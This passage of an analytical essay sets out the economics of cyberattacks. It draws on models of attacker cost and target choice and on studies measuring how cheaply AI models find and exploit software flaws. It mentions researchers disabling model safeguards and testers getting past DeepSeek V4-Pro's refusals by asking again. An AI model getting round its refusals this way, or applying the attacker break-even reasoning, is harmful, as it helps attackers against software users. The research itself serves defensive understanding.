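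Irregular describes the same relative protection for companies. A software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion, because the people capable of one have more valuable targets. Cheap AI agents threaten this protection even if the cost of an exploit doesn't fall. An attacker who can pay for one more agent can attack a small product without taking a skilled person off a popular one. The small product is then worth attacking whenever the attack is profitable, even if other targets are more profitable.

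### Evidence that the fixed cost holds attackers back

The best evidence comes from before the current AI models. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, separated the large cost of developing a new exploit from the small cost of keeping an old one working. In their model, a mass attacker puts off developing a new exploit as long as

C/(rN) > δ/(λ + δ) · (θ′ − θ)

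C is the cost of the new exploit, and rN is the most the attacker could earn from all N machines. The attacker can reach a share θ of the machines with the old exploits and θ′ with the new one added. The fraction δ/(λ + δ) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how fast owners install patches (λ) and how much less the attacker values later income (δ).

An attacker who can already exploit one flaw in a version of a program reaches no additional machines by exploiting a second flaw in the same version. The second exploit gains the attacker nothing, so it isn't worth building. If building exploits cost nothing, nothing would restrain the attacker from exploiting every flaw. Allodi and colleagues note that this is the "all-powerful" attacker of traditional security models.

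One study tested a model of attacker behavior on about two million records of attacks that the security company Symantec had detected on its customers' computers. Mass attackers mostly used one exploit per software version, preferred flaws that were easy to exploit, and were slow to replace exploits that worked. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

The main exception was a pair of flaws in the web browser Internet Explorer 7. Attackers used both, although one would have been enough. The code for the second exploit was the first exploit's code rearranged, with different variable names, so it took almost no work to develop. This is a single case, but it is the closest thing in the data to a test of what attackers do when a new exploit is that easy to develop.

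The model explains only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge that the pattern might have another cause, such as only a handful of people being able to write exploits, though they think this unlikely because many sellers were competing in underground markets. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found a related pattern in one such market, where attackers were less likely to use expensive exploits on a large scale.

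These markets also let a developer who rents an exploit to many criminals spread its fixed cost over all their victims. According to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), criminals can now buy almost everything as a service, including malware, phishing and access to company networks, usually for less than it would cost to do the same work themselves with AI. Renting makes attacks on popular software even cheaper, but it helps much less with attacks on a product with 10,000 users, because there are few victims to spread the cost over.

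### When each victim costs more than they bring in

So far the example has ignored what attackers spend on each victim. In Carlini's formula this cost is already part of the profit per victim, but it is clearer to write it separately. Let n be the number of victims, g the gain from each, c the per-target cost and F the fixed cost:

value = n(g − c) − F

The attacker breaks even at n = F/(g − c) victims, and only if g is greater than c.

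Now suppose the attacker has to spend $60 on each of the 100 victims in the example, perhaps to get around a different network setup and negotiate a payment. Each victim brings in $50, so the attacker loses $10 on each, or $1,000 in total, even if the exploit is free. With 10 million users, there would be 100,000 victims and the loss would grow to $1 million.

| Fixed cost | Per-target cost | Result with 10,000 users | Users needed to break even |
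|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0 | −$45,000 | 100,000 |
| $500 | $0 | +$4,500 | 1,000 |
| $50,000 | $60 | −$51,000 | No number is enough |
| $500 | $60 | −$1,500 | No number is enough |
| $50,000 | $10 | −$46,000 | 125,000 |
| $500 | $10 | +$3,500 | 1,250 |

Herley's two conditions still leave the attacker a way to profit, because $50 is only the average value of a victim. Suppose ten of the victims are worth $320 each and the other 90 are worth $20 each, which still totals $5,000. If the attacker can identify those ten, attacking only them earns 10 × ($320 − $60) = $2,600, enough to pay for a $500 exploit. The other 90 are safe, even though the exploit works on them, because attacking one costs $60 and earns only $20. If the per-target cost falls to $10, they lose that protection, because attacking each one earns a $10 profit.

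Real attacks rarely fit neatly into one of Herley's two classes. *The Cost of Repetition* (Fruböse and Hetzel, 2026) describes four ways in which costs grow with the number of attacks. Self-replicating malware costs almost nothing to repeat, while breaking open cars costs the same every time. Developing malware for one class of device gets cheaper with experience. Getting past layered detection systems can become more expensive with repetition, partly because larger groups of attackers need more coordination. The cheapest method for a single victim may therefore not be the cheapest for a hundred, and an attack whose initial cost looks too high for one attempt can be worthwhile if the attacker repeats it.

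Attackers have traditionally kept both costs bearable by going either broad or deep. A broad attack hits millions of people in the same way, and a deep one puts great effort into a single valuable target, such as a bank. Carlini and colleagues, who use these terms, note that attackers can almost never do both, which is why an ordinary person seldom has to worry about a highly skilled intruder. The same limit helps explain why ransomware is so popular. Nearly everyone wants their files back, so criminals can make the same demand of every victim without finding out what else is on the computer. Each machine probably holds something more valuable, but searching a million of them used to cost too much.

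Language models could make attacks both broad and deep by doing that search. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* describes agents that go through a victim's documents, images and system settings after a break-in and adapt the attack to what they find. In the formula, this lowers c and may raise g, because a tailored demand can be larger than a generic one. As of September 2026, the most damaging kinds of attack still need people. MalwareTech notes that state espionage and ransomware attacks aimed at particular companies are at most partly automated, although most other attacks run automatically.

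A fall in the fixed cost therefore exposes software with few users, such as specialized business programs and uncommon devices, as long as attacking each user brings in more than it costs. A fall in the per-target cost exposes people and firms with little to steal, whatever software they use, including the most popular products, for which attackers already have exploits. A household with an unusual router may be protected by both costs. In the table, an attacker with a fixed cost of $50,000 and a per-target cost of $60 still loses money if only the fixed cost falls to $500 or only the per-target cost falls to $10. If both fall, the attacker makes $3,500.

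## How attackers choose among many possible targets

In the last example, the attacker knew which ten of the hundred victims were worth $320 each. Real attackers seldom know this, so they have to guess, and the work they put into a wrong guess is wasted. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), calculated how wrong guesses affect an attacker's profit. His result explains why hardly any people are attacked even though many are vulnerable and worth attacking.

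### The cost of a wrong guess

Herley calls a target viable if attacking it brings a net gain, G. Attacking any other target costs C and brings nothing. The richest people in the world are easy to identify, but they aren't viable targets unless the attacker has a way to get their money out. Similarly, a criminal who steals a bank password gains nothing without a way to make a transfer that the bank can't reverse.

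Among N users, M are viable, and the density of viable users is d = M/N. The attacker can observe a few things about each user, such as where they live and work, and attacks those who look promising enough. A true positive is a viable user whom the attacker attacks, and a false positive is a non-viable one. If tp is the share of all viable users attacked and fp the share of all non-viable users attacked, the expected return is

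E{R} = (d · tp · G − (1 − d) · fp · C) · N

Attacking everybody makes both shares equal to 1, and that is profitable only if

d > C/(G + C)

If 1% of users are viable targets, an attacker who tries everyone needs each success to bring in 99 times what a failure costs just to break even. Spammers can ignore this because each attempt costs them almost nothing, but targeted attackers spend more on each target, so they have to be selective.

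The attacker's only choice is how promising a user must look. A loose standard catches more viable users but also more of the others. Profit is highest at the standard where loosening it slightly would raise tp by this many times as much as it raises fp:

(1 − d)/d · C/G

When this number is large, the attacker should target only people who look certain to be viable, which means not attacking most of the viable targets.

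### Why rare victims are so hard to reach

In Herley's main example, an attacker shown one viable and one non-viable user picks the viable one 90% of the time, and a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. The first two rows below are Herley's. The third uses the same assumptions, except that a failure costs a tenth as much.

| Viable users | Gain divided by cost | Viable users attacked | Whole population attacked | Victims in whole population |
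|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 82% | 24.6% | 8.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 34% | 1.6% | 0.34% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 80% | 18% | 0.80% |

Between the first two rows, viable users become ten times rarer but victims become 24 times rarer, because the attacker also has to be stricter and so attacks a smaller share of the viable users. The effect grows as viable users become rarer. For an attacker with the same judgment and a gain of 100 times the cost, going from one viable user in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

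Herley returned to this in his 2014 article, whose published version is *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. He argued there that a profit-seeking attacker has to choose targets, break in and turn access into money, and that researchers had mostly studied the break-in. For the choice of targets he used Bayes' theorem. When viable users are rare, the chance that a promising-looking user really is viable is roughly

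d · P(signs | viable)/P(signs | non-viable)

so it falls in proportion to d. Signs that give a 90% chance of success when one user in 100 is viable give only 0.09% when one in 100,000 is, according to Herley. That figure is too low, because the approximation fails when the chance is as high as 90%. The full theorem gives about 0.9%, which is still a hundredfold fall.

The internet's size doesn't help the attacker. If one user in 10,000 is viable, there are 200,000 viable users among two billion, but an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to succeed must find signs that are 500 times as common among viable users as among the rest. Herley compares this with mammography, where a positive result is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it, even though doctors have had decades of practice and millions of cases to learn from. He describes a Catch-22 in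 which the attacker must find viable victims to learn how to recognize them, which is hardest when they are rare.

Even an attack with a good average return can ruin a small attacker. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each attempt costs $20. An attacker with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. Until an attempt succeeds, the attacker can't tell whether the plan is bad or just unlucky. Optimism can also make an attacker greatly overestimate the return. In another of Herley's examples, the attacker overestimates the density of viable targets tenfold and the gain fivefold, and assumes 99% accuracy in judging targets when the true figure is 90%. The return is almost 7,000 times smaller than expected.

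The model also quantifies Florêncio and Herley's point that users benefit when they are careless in different ways from one another. If the viable users in the second row of the table were split evenly among 20 unrelated weaknesses, the attacker's best strategy would reach about 2% of them, compared with 34% when they all share one weakness.

For these results, Herley assumed that the attacker's scores follow two overlapping bell curves, one for viable users and one for everyone else. He had no data on how well real criminals judge targets. A different curve would change the size of the drop but not its direction.

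### Why scammers want skeptics to leave

Herley applied the model to emails that promise a share of a stolen fortune in return for help moving it. On a website that collects such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Naming Nigeria seems foolish, since many people know this as the "Nigerian" scam and a scammer who invents the whole story could just as easily claim to be from Switzerland.

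Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but when somebody replies, the scammer has to correspond with them, sometimes for a long time and by phone. Anyone who replies and later grows suspicious is a false positive, and those who back out just before paying waste the most effort. An absurd story makes sensible people delete the email, so the few who answer are unusually gullible. A more believable email would bring more replies, and even more victims, but less profit, because the scammer would spend more time on people who never pay.

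Herley's explanation fits the emails but is untested, because he did not measure any scammer's earnings. It predicts that scammers would have less reason to deter skeptical people with an absurd story if a chatbot could carry on the correspondence for pennies.

Defenders can apply the same reasoning by creating fake victims, which use up an attacker's time and lower the density of real ones. Some volunteers already do this by drawing scammers into pointless conversations. Herley thought banks might create phantom accounts for the same purpose. With the 90% judge and a gain of 20 times the cost, enough decoys to lower the density from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would cut the number of victims 45-fold. This defense also weakens when follow-up takes little time or money, because a decoy protects others only by wasting something the attacker is short of.

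### What remains to be done after a scan

Attackers who exploit software can start narrowing down their targets with less effort than scammers can, by mass scanning. They send a small request to a very large number of internet addresses and record which ones answer. An answer may reveal what software is running at that address, and sometimes which version.

Scanning the internet for targets has taken little time or money for more than a decade. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the use of ZMap, a free scanning program that researchers released in 2013. At the top speed the paper gives for an ordinary gigabit connection, ZMap can send one request to each of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in the older internet address system in less than an hour. In early 2024, it accounted for about 35% of the internet-wide scanning traffic measured. Most of its traffic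 came from security companies and cloud providers, which use it to find exposed machines and warn their owners. Attackers also use ZMap, and two families of malware that hijack household devices include it.

A scan alone isn't enough for an attacker to choose a target. Durumeric and colleagues note that a reply from an address doesn't reliably mean a real service is running there, because equipment in between often replies instead. They write that most of the work therefore happens in follow-up scans. A criminal then has to find out whether the machine is truly vulnerable or a decoy, who owns it, whether it holds anything valuable, and whether the owner would pay.

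In Herley's terms, a scan raises the density of viable targets by discarding machines that can't be viable. Suppose a scan that costs almost nothing finds 10,000 machines running some product, and 100 of them are viable, each worth $3,000 to the attacker after costs. If checking each hit takes $50 of a person's time, the 9,900 false positives cost $495,000 and the 100 successes bring in $300,000, so the attack isn't worth attempting. If the same check costs $1, the false positives cost $9,900 and the attacker makes about $290,000.

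AI reduces the work of checking targets, since language models can read scan results, look up a system's owner, and search a victim's files. CrowdSec's *The 2025 Crowd-Powered Vulnerability & Exploitation Report* lists AI assistance, automated scanning, and disposable cloud servers as reasons attackers can now operate worldwide at very low cost, although the security company's summary gives no prices.

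The third row of Herley's table shows the effect. The attacker's best standard depends on d and C only through (1 − d)/d · C/G, so a tenfold fall in C almost exactly offsets a tenfold fall in density. Users who were safe because few others were like them lose most of that safety, and 80% of the viable ones are attacked instead of 34%. The attacker also attacks eleven times as many people overall. AI may improve the attacker's judgment as well. Where the best standard requires tp to rise 100 times as fast as fp, a 90% judge attacks 5% of viable targets and a 99% judge attacks 59%. But AI still needs examples of viable victims to learn from, so a lower cost of checking is the safer prediction.

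### The small share of flaws that attackers use

The record of attacks shows this selectivity. Root Evidence (2026), a security company, examined 253,912 flaws published between January 2018 and mid-July 2026 and found confirmed exploitation of 3,769, or 1.48%. The share stayed below 2.2% in every full year. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found exploitation activity for about 6% of 237,687 flaws, using millions of observations from a global network of contributors. The estimates probably differ mainly because Root Evidence relied on catalogues of confirmed exploitation, while Cyentia counted any exploitation activity its contributors saw.

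Most of the flaws that attackers use affect very few organizations. Half of the exploited flaws in Cyentia's data never appeared at more than 0.02% of organizations, and fewer than 5% appeared at more than 10%. Attackers also keep using old flaws. About 38% of exploitation attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier.

The number of published flaws has meanwhile kept rising. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 17,004 flaws published in October 2026, four times as many as a year before. Microsoft's release that month covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited, according to Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026).

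Neither number in the ratio of exploited to published flaws is a clean measure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, deliberately shows the two counts without dividing them. For the first eight months of 2026, it shows 57,883 published flaws and 674 newly listed as exploited, and it notes that the published count grew partly because more organizations are now allowed to issue the official identifiers. The exploited count depends on who is looking for attacks. VulnCheck's own decoy machines detected attacks on only 61 of the 495 flaws that Garrity recorded as newly exploited in the first half of 2026, and 79 different sources were the first to report exploitation of at least one.

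### Attackers who avoid work

Allodi and colleagues studied this selectiveness machine by machine, using Symantec records from more than a million computers, each followed for up to three years. They matched attack signatures, the patterns security software uses to recognize attacks, to the flaws those attacks used. They dropped 112 of the 1,573 signatures because these could stand for several flaws. They then paired earlier attacks with later ones and recorded, for each pair, the delay between the two attacks and the number of machines that received both.

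For browser plug-ins, attacks followed the order the model predicts. Repeats of the same exploit were most common, followed by new exploits for other versions, then second exploits for the same version. Office programs had no new exploits. For server software, the numbers of new exploits for old and new versions were too close to tell apart. Until about 800 days after an attack, a machine was more likely to be attacked again through the same flaw than through a different one.

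The main estimates come from 2.3 million observations and control for the user's country and habits. When the later flaw was easy to exploit, the pair of attacks reached 27% to 37% fewer machines, depending on the statistical method. A later flaw that gave the attacker full control was associated with 14% to 27% more machines. Each extra year between attacks was associated with 7% to 9% fewer machines.

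The first estimate matters most because it suggests that attackers accept fewer potential victims when exploits are easier to build, as the break-even calculation predicts. But ease of exploitation is a stand-in for cost, which nobody observed. The data are also from 2013 or earlier and cover one company's customers.

### Scarce attention or useless flaws

The share, whether 1% or 6%, would be just as low if attackers had plenty of time but most flaws were no use to them, so it doesn't measure how limited their attention is.

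Several points support this second reading. Many flaws do little damage or can be used only by somebody who is already inside the system. Mass attackers, as Allodi and colleagues note, generally want flaws that they can exploit remotely and without any action by the victim. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a Microsoft study, found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of flaws. Attackers' choices are also fairly predictable. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, describes a model that ranks flaws by the likelihood of exploitation and scores 0.633, where random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect prediction 1. But attackers short of time would also pick the best flaws first, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter.

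Flaws with public exploit code make a better test, since somebody has already done the skilled work. VulnCheck's *Real World Exploit Report* counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025, roughly one in five of that year's total. Attackers used only about 1% of the year's flaws before it ended, and they should have used many more if writing exploits were the only obstacle. But much of the new code was AI-generated and some of it did not work, which weakens the test. An attacker with a public exploit also still has to do all the checking that follows a scan.

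Severity scores don't show which flaws are useful to attackers. In *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, Heaton (2026) found evidence of exploitation for 626 of 54,012 flaws that scored 9 or more out of 10. About one in nine exploited flaws scored below 7. A severity score describes what a flaw lets someone do to a machine, not how many machines have the flaw or whether their owners have anything worth taking.

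The two readings overlap here. Some flaws are useless to attackers however little they cost to exploit, because they do no harm or because an attacker would already need access to the system. Others, like the one in the earlier example of a product with 10,000 users, are useless only because exploiting them has cost too much, and cheap AI could change that.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit could keep falling even if they started on hundreds of small products they had never touched. Defenders using AI are now publishing thousands of flaws in products that researchers already study closely. Most of these will be redundant, because a second flaw in a version that attackers can already exploit gains them nothing. Garrity found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. That is reassuring about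 those flaws, but it is little evidence about software that nobody has examined.

Unexamined software is missing from all of these counts, since a flaw is listed only after somebody finds and reports it. The number of exploited flaws on record rose sharply from 2024, which Garrity links to three security firms that began assigning identifiers to large numbers of flaws in WordPress add-ons. Attackers may have been using such flaws for years before anyone counted them.

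A better test would count attacked products instead of flaws, and group them by number of users. If attackers were limited by skilled attention, the number of small products with a first recorded attack should grow as AI gets cheaper. If the flaws in small products were never useful to attackers, that number should hardly change, however many flaws AI finds.

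## What AI has done to the cost of finding and exploiting flaws

Counting attacked products would show whether attackers have changed their habits, but researchers can measure attackers' costs sooner by paying an AI model to search software for flaws and comparing the bill with what it finds. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, the 2025 paper whose economic model supplied the break-even numbers above, includes an early demonstration on the kind of software that nobody examines.

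### Two hundred browser extensions for $270

The researchers picked 200 extensions, small add-on programs for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Extensions are easy for a language model to examine because developers distribute them as readable code. The researchers left out any with more than 500 kilobytes of code so that the model could read each one whole. They gave the code to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to report any vulnerabilities.

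The model flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked all 54 by hand and confirmed 19 flaws, 3 of high severity and 16 of medium severity. The model fees came to $270, which is $1.35 per extension scanned, $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per high-severity flaw. The researchers wrote to the developers, but only one replied and fixed the flaw. The paper suggests that the developers' lack of interest partly explains why the flaws existed.

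The $270 leaves out the cost of having a person check the reports, most of which were wrong. If each report takes an hour to check at $50 an hour, checking all 54 costs $2,700, ten times the model fees. Searching and checking together then cost $990 per high-severity flaw. At the 50 cents per user assumed earlier, an extension with 1,000 users is worth $500 to an attacker, which would cover the $90 in model fees per flaw but not the $900 for checking.

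The models of the time also could not turn the flaws into working exploits. Proving that an exploit worked often meant opening accounts on websites or taking other real-world steps, which the models refused to do or did slowly. For comparison, the paper cites an average reward of $501 for reporting this type of flaw to companies with millions of users. It concludes that attacking the extensions was very unlikely to be profitable at 2025 prices, but could become profitable if later models did the same work for much less.

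### A search that paid for itself

Later in 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured profit more directly in a joint project of Anthropic's fellowship program and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. They studied smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and move it automatically. Their code is often public, and someone who finds the right kind of flaw can take the money at once, so each flaw has a monetary value. The researchers ran every test on a simulated copy of the blockchain, and nobody lost money.

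The researchers assembled 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models together produced working exploits for 207 of them. Because the models might have learned about some of these thefts in training, the researchers separately examined contracts robbed after the training data ended. Three of the newest models together exploited 19 of those, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million in simulated money. The best result had been doubling every 1.3 months. But the dollar totals partly reflect how much the contracts held, which mainly determined an exploit's yield, and two contracts accounted for 92% of the money.

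These results don't show a profit, because every contract in the set was already known to be vulnerable. A real attacker has to pay for searching all the sound ones too. The researchers therefore ran a second test on new contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9,437,874 contracts that people had created on one blockchain between April and October 2025, and narrowed them down in four steps:

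| Contracts kept | Number left |
|---|---|
| Those that follow the standard format for tokens | 73,542 |
| Those whose tokens someone traded in September | 39,000 |
| Those with published source code | 23,500 |
| Those with at least $1,000 available on exchanges | 2,849 |

Running OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of the 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. GPT-5 found two unreported flaws and wrote working exploits for both, which earned $3,694 in the simulation. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and exploit and brought in $1,847, a profit of $109.

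That margin comes from two flaws, one worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200. If GPT-5 had missed the smaller one, the search would have lost almost $1,000. If it had found the larger one in June, when the contract held more money, that flaw alone would have brought in nearly $19,000. The fees don't include pay for the people who built the system. But the filters were simple, and Xiao and colleagues regard $1,738 as a rough upper limit, since an attacker who chose contracts better would waste fewer runs.

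Even at $1.22 a contract, the researchers had to choose their targets by value, because running GPT-5 on all 9.4 million contracts would have cost about $11.5 million. They examined fewer than one in 3,000. Only about one in 1,400 of the contracts they examined had a flaw that GPT-5 could exploit. By Herley's rule for attacking everybody, an attacker needs to make about 1,400 times the cost of a run, or roughly $1,740, from each success. This is more than the $1,000 minimum, so some of the contracts they examined were probably not worth the cost of a run.

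Examining the 20,651 contracts excluded at the last step would have cost another $25,000. If flaws were equally common there and each was worth less than $1,000, the search would have found about 14 and lost more than $10,000. But if a run cost 12 cents, a success would have to bring in only about $170 to cover the search, and many of these contracts would be worth examining. Costs have been falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%, so the same computing budget bought 3.4 times as many exploits as six months earlier.

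Other people were already looking at contracts this small. Four days after GPT-5 found the smaller flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. The researchers had found no way to contact that contract's developer. The developers of the other contract didn't reply, and a well-meaning anonymous hacker moved its money to safety and returned it to the owners. The study doesn't establish whether the attacker or the hacker used AI.

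Smart contracts are unusually convenient targets because a thief doesn't have to break into a victim's network, negotiate a ransom or get a transfer past a bank. The study therefore measures the fixed cost with almost no per-target cost. Flaws in a hospital's booking system may be no harder to find, but making money from one takes much more work.

### Exploits become the cheaper half

GPT-5 found and exploited the contract flaws in a single run. In ordinary software, finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate jobs, and until early 2026 AI models were much better at finding flaws. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in 2025.

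Anthropic then had the same model try to exploit the flaws. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two exploits, and both worked only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its normal protections. The company concluded that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it.

This changed within weeks. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the Firefox test with Anthropic's next major model. It succeeded in producing a working exploit 181 times, though several of these exploits may use the same flaw. The paper doesn't give the cost of the repeat, but even if it had cost ten times as much as the original test, each success would have cost about $220, compared with $2,000 before.

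The team also ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale, where the fifth level means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth in ten projects.

Searching well-tested software remained expensive. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw, since fixed, and several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. Similarly, the two successful runs in the smart-contract study would have cost only about $2.44 if somebody had known where to look.

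An attacker who starts from a known flaw doesn't have to search for it, because the published fix shows where the mistake was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit took half a day and cost less than $1,000.

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) measured the costs more systematically, using 21 flaws in the core of Windows that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026. Each model got only what an attacker would have had on the day the fix came out. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in fees. For eight of them, it then built a complete exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, which none of the other models did. Those eight exploits cost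 $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

| Task | Model | Model fees | Result | Fees per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in 200 browser extensions, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $270 | 19 flaws, 3 of high severity | $14, or $90 for high severity |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in 2,849 smart contracts, October 2025 | GPT-5 | $3,476 | 2 exploits | $1,738 |
| Exploiting Firefox flaws with some protections removed, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About $4,000 | 2 crude exploits | About $2,000 |
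| Triggering known Windows flaws, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About $2,200 | 18 flaws | About $120 |
| Fully exploiting known Windows flaws, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | $15,700 | 8 complete exploits | About $2,000 |

The last two rows suggest that exploiting a flaw still costs about 16 times as much as triggering it, but the cost of building exploits has fallen the most since 2025. In 2025, finding a flaw in neglected code already cost only a few dollars, but the models that searched the extensions couldn't build an exploit at any price. Opus 4.6 could occasionally build a crude one for $2,000, and a few months later $2,000 was enough to build a complete exploit for Windows. Human developers in RAND's records took a median of 22 days to build an exploit.

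These Windows exploits are only part of an attack, since the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine as an ordinary user. The fees also apply only if the AI company allows the work. Xiao and colleagues had switched off the safeguards on the publicly available models they tested, and Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations.

Prices have dropped since. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to the price-listing site LLM Reference. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices 68% lower, at $8 and $40, for a later model in the same line. If that model needed the same number of tokens, a Windows exploit would cost about $630. At 50 cents per user, an exploit at that cost would pay for itself once a product had about 1,260 users, and an exploit for a small product would probably take less work than one for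 Windows.

Academic tests show the same jump in the ability to develop exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two of them. One is ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built from 41 patched flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of that component for 21 of the flaws. No other model did so for any flaw in the same setup. The only other model on the scoreboard to succeed used its own special tools and did so for two flaws.

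The second test, ExploitGym, has 898 already-fixed flaws in widely used software and gives each model two hours per flaw, with some protections turned off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. ExploitGym estimates that 60% to 70% of the flaws are exploitable, so Mythos Preview exploited about a quarter of those. Cheng and colleagues also updated the smart-contract benchmark with 12 contracts that attackers had stolen from in 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulated money, and the doubling time had shortened to 0.7 months.

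### Better models or bigger budgets

Most of these measurements come from the company that sells the models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used outside evidence as well. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-making, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausibly 3 to 13), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were close to the maximum score on older benchmarks.

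Epoch AI found the evidence on finding flaws much harder to interpret. When Mythos Preview came into use in April and May 2026, the number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organizations rose 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also put up to $100 million in free usage into Project Glasswing, the program through which those selected organizations used the model to secure their software. That much spending on searching should uncover more flaws even with an older model. The startup AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

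The best test of Mythos Preview itself was curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This result is weak evidence about the long tail of neglected products, because curl has been checked so thoroughly. Older, cheaper models may be good enough to find flaws in software that nobody has checked before.

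Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws lies mainly in fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws are serious. Fewer false alarms could matter a lot, because two thirds of the reports in the browser-extension experiment were false, and checking them was the largest cost in the example. Cheaper exploits also make flaws cheaper to find, because a model that can build an exploit can check its own findings by testing whether they lead to a working one. If such checks had removed the $2,700 of checking, finding each high-severity flaw in the extensions would have cost $90 instead of $990, and an extension with 1,000 users would have been worth attacking on the assumed figures. Defenders pay the same prices and gain from the same improvement.

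### How soon everyone has these models

An attacker who uses a company's model has to get past its safeguards, and the company can monitor the account and close it. Neither applies to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two of them in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The more capable was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

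Open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less than the $12.50 for Opus 4.5. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against assuming this, because its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump of April 2026. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another model it planned to make open. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 did significantly worse than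 the newest closed models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two estimates of the lag rest on different tests, but neither suggests that attackers have to wait much more than half a year for an uncontrolled equivalent of what the leading companies sell.

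### The cost of using an exploit on many systems

Xiao and colleagues note in their Windows study that an attacker with a working exploit must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and money that the study did not measure. Getting an exploit to its victims was also the least well measured part of an attack before 2026. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the available tests for each stage of an attack. It rated both the number and the quality of tests as very limited for getting into a victim's system, installing malware there and controlling it remotely.

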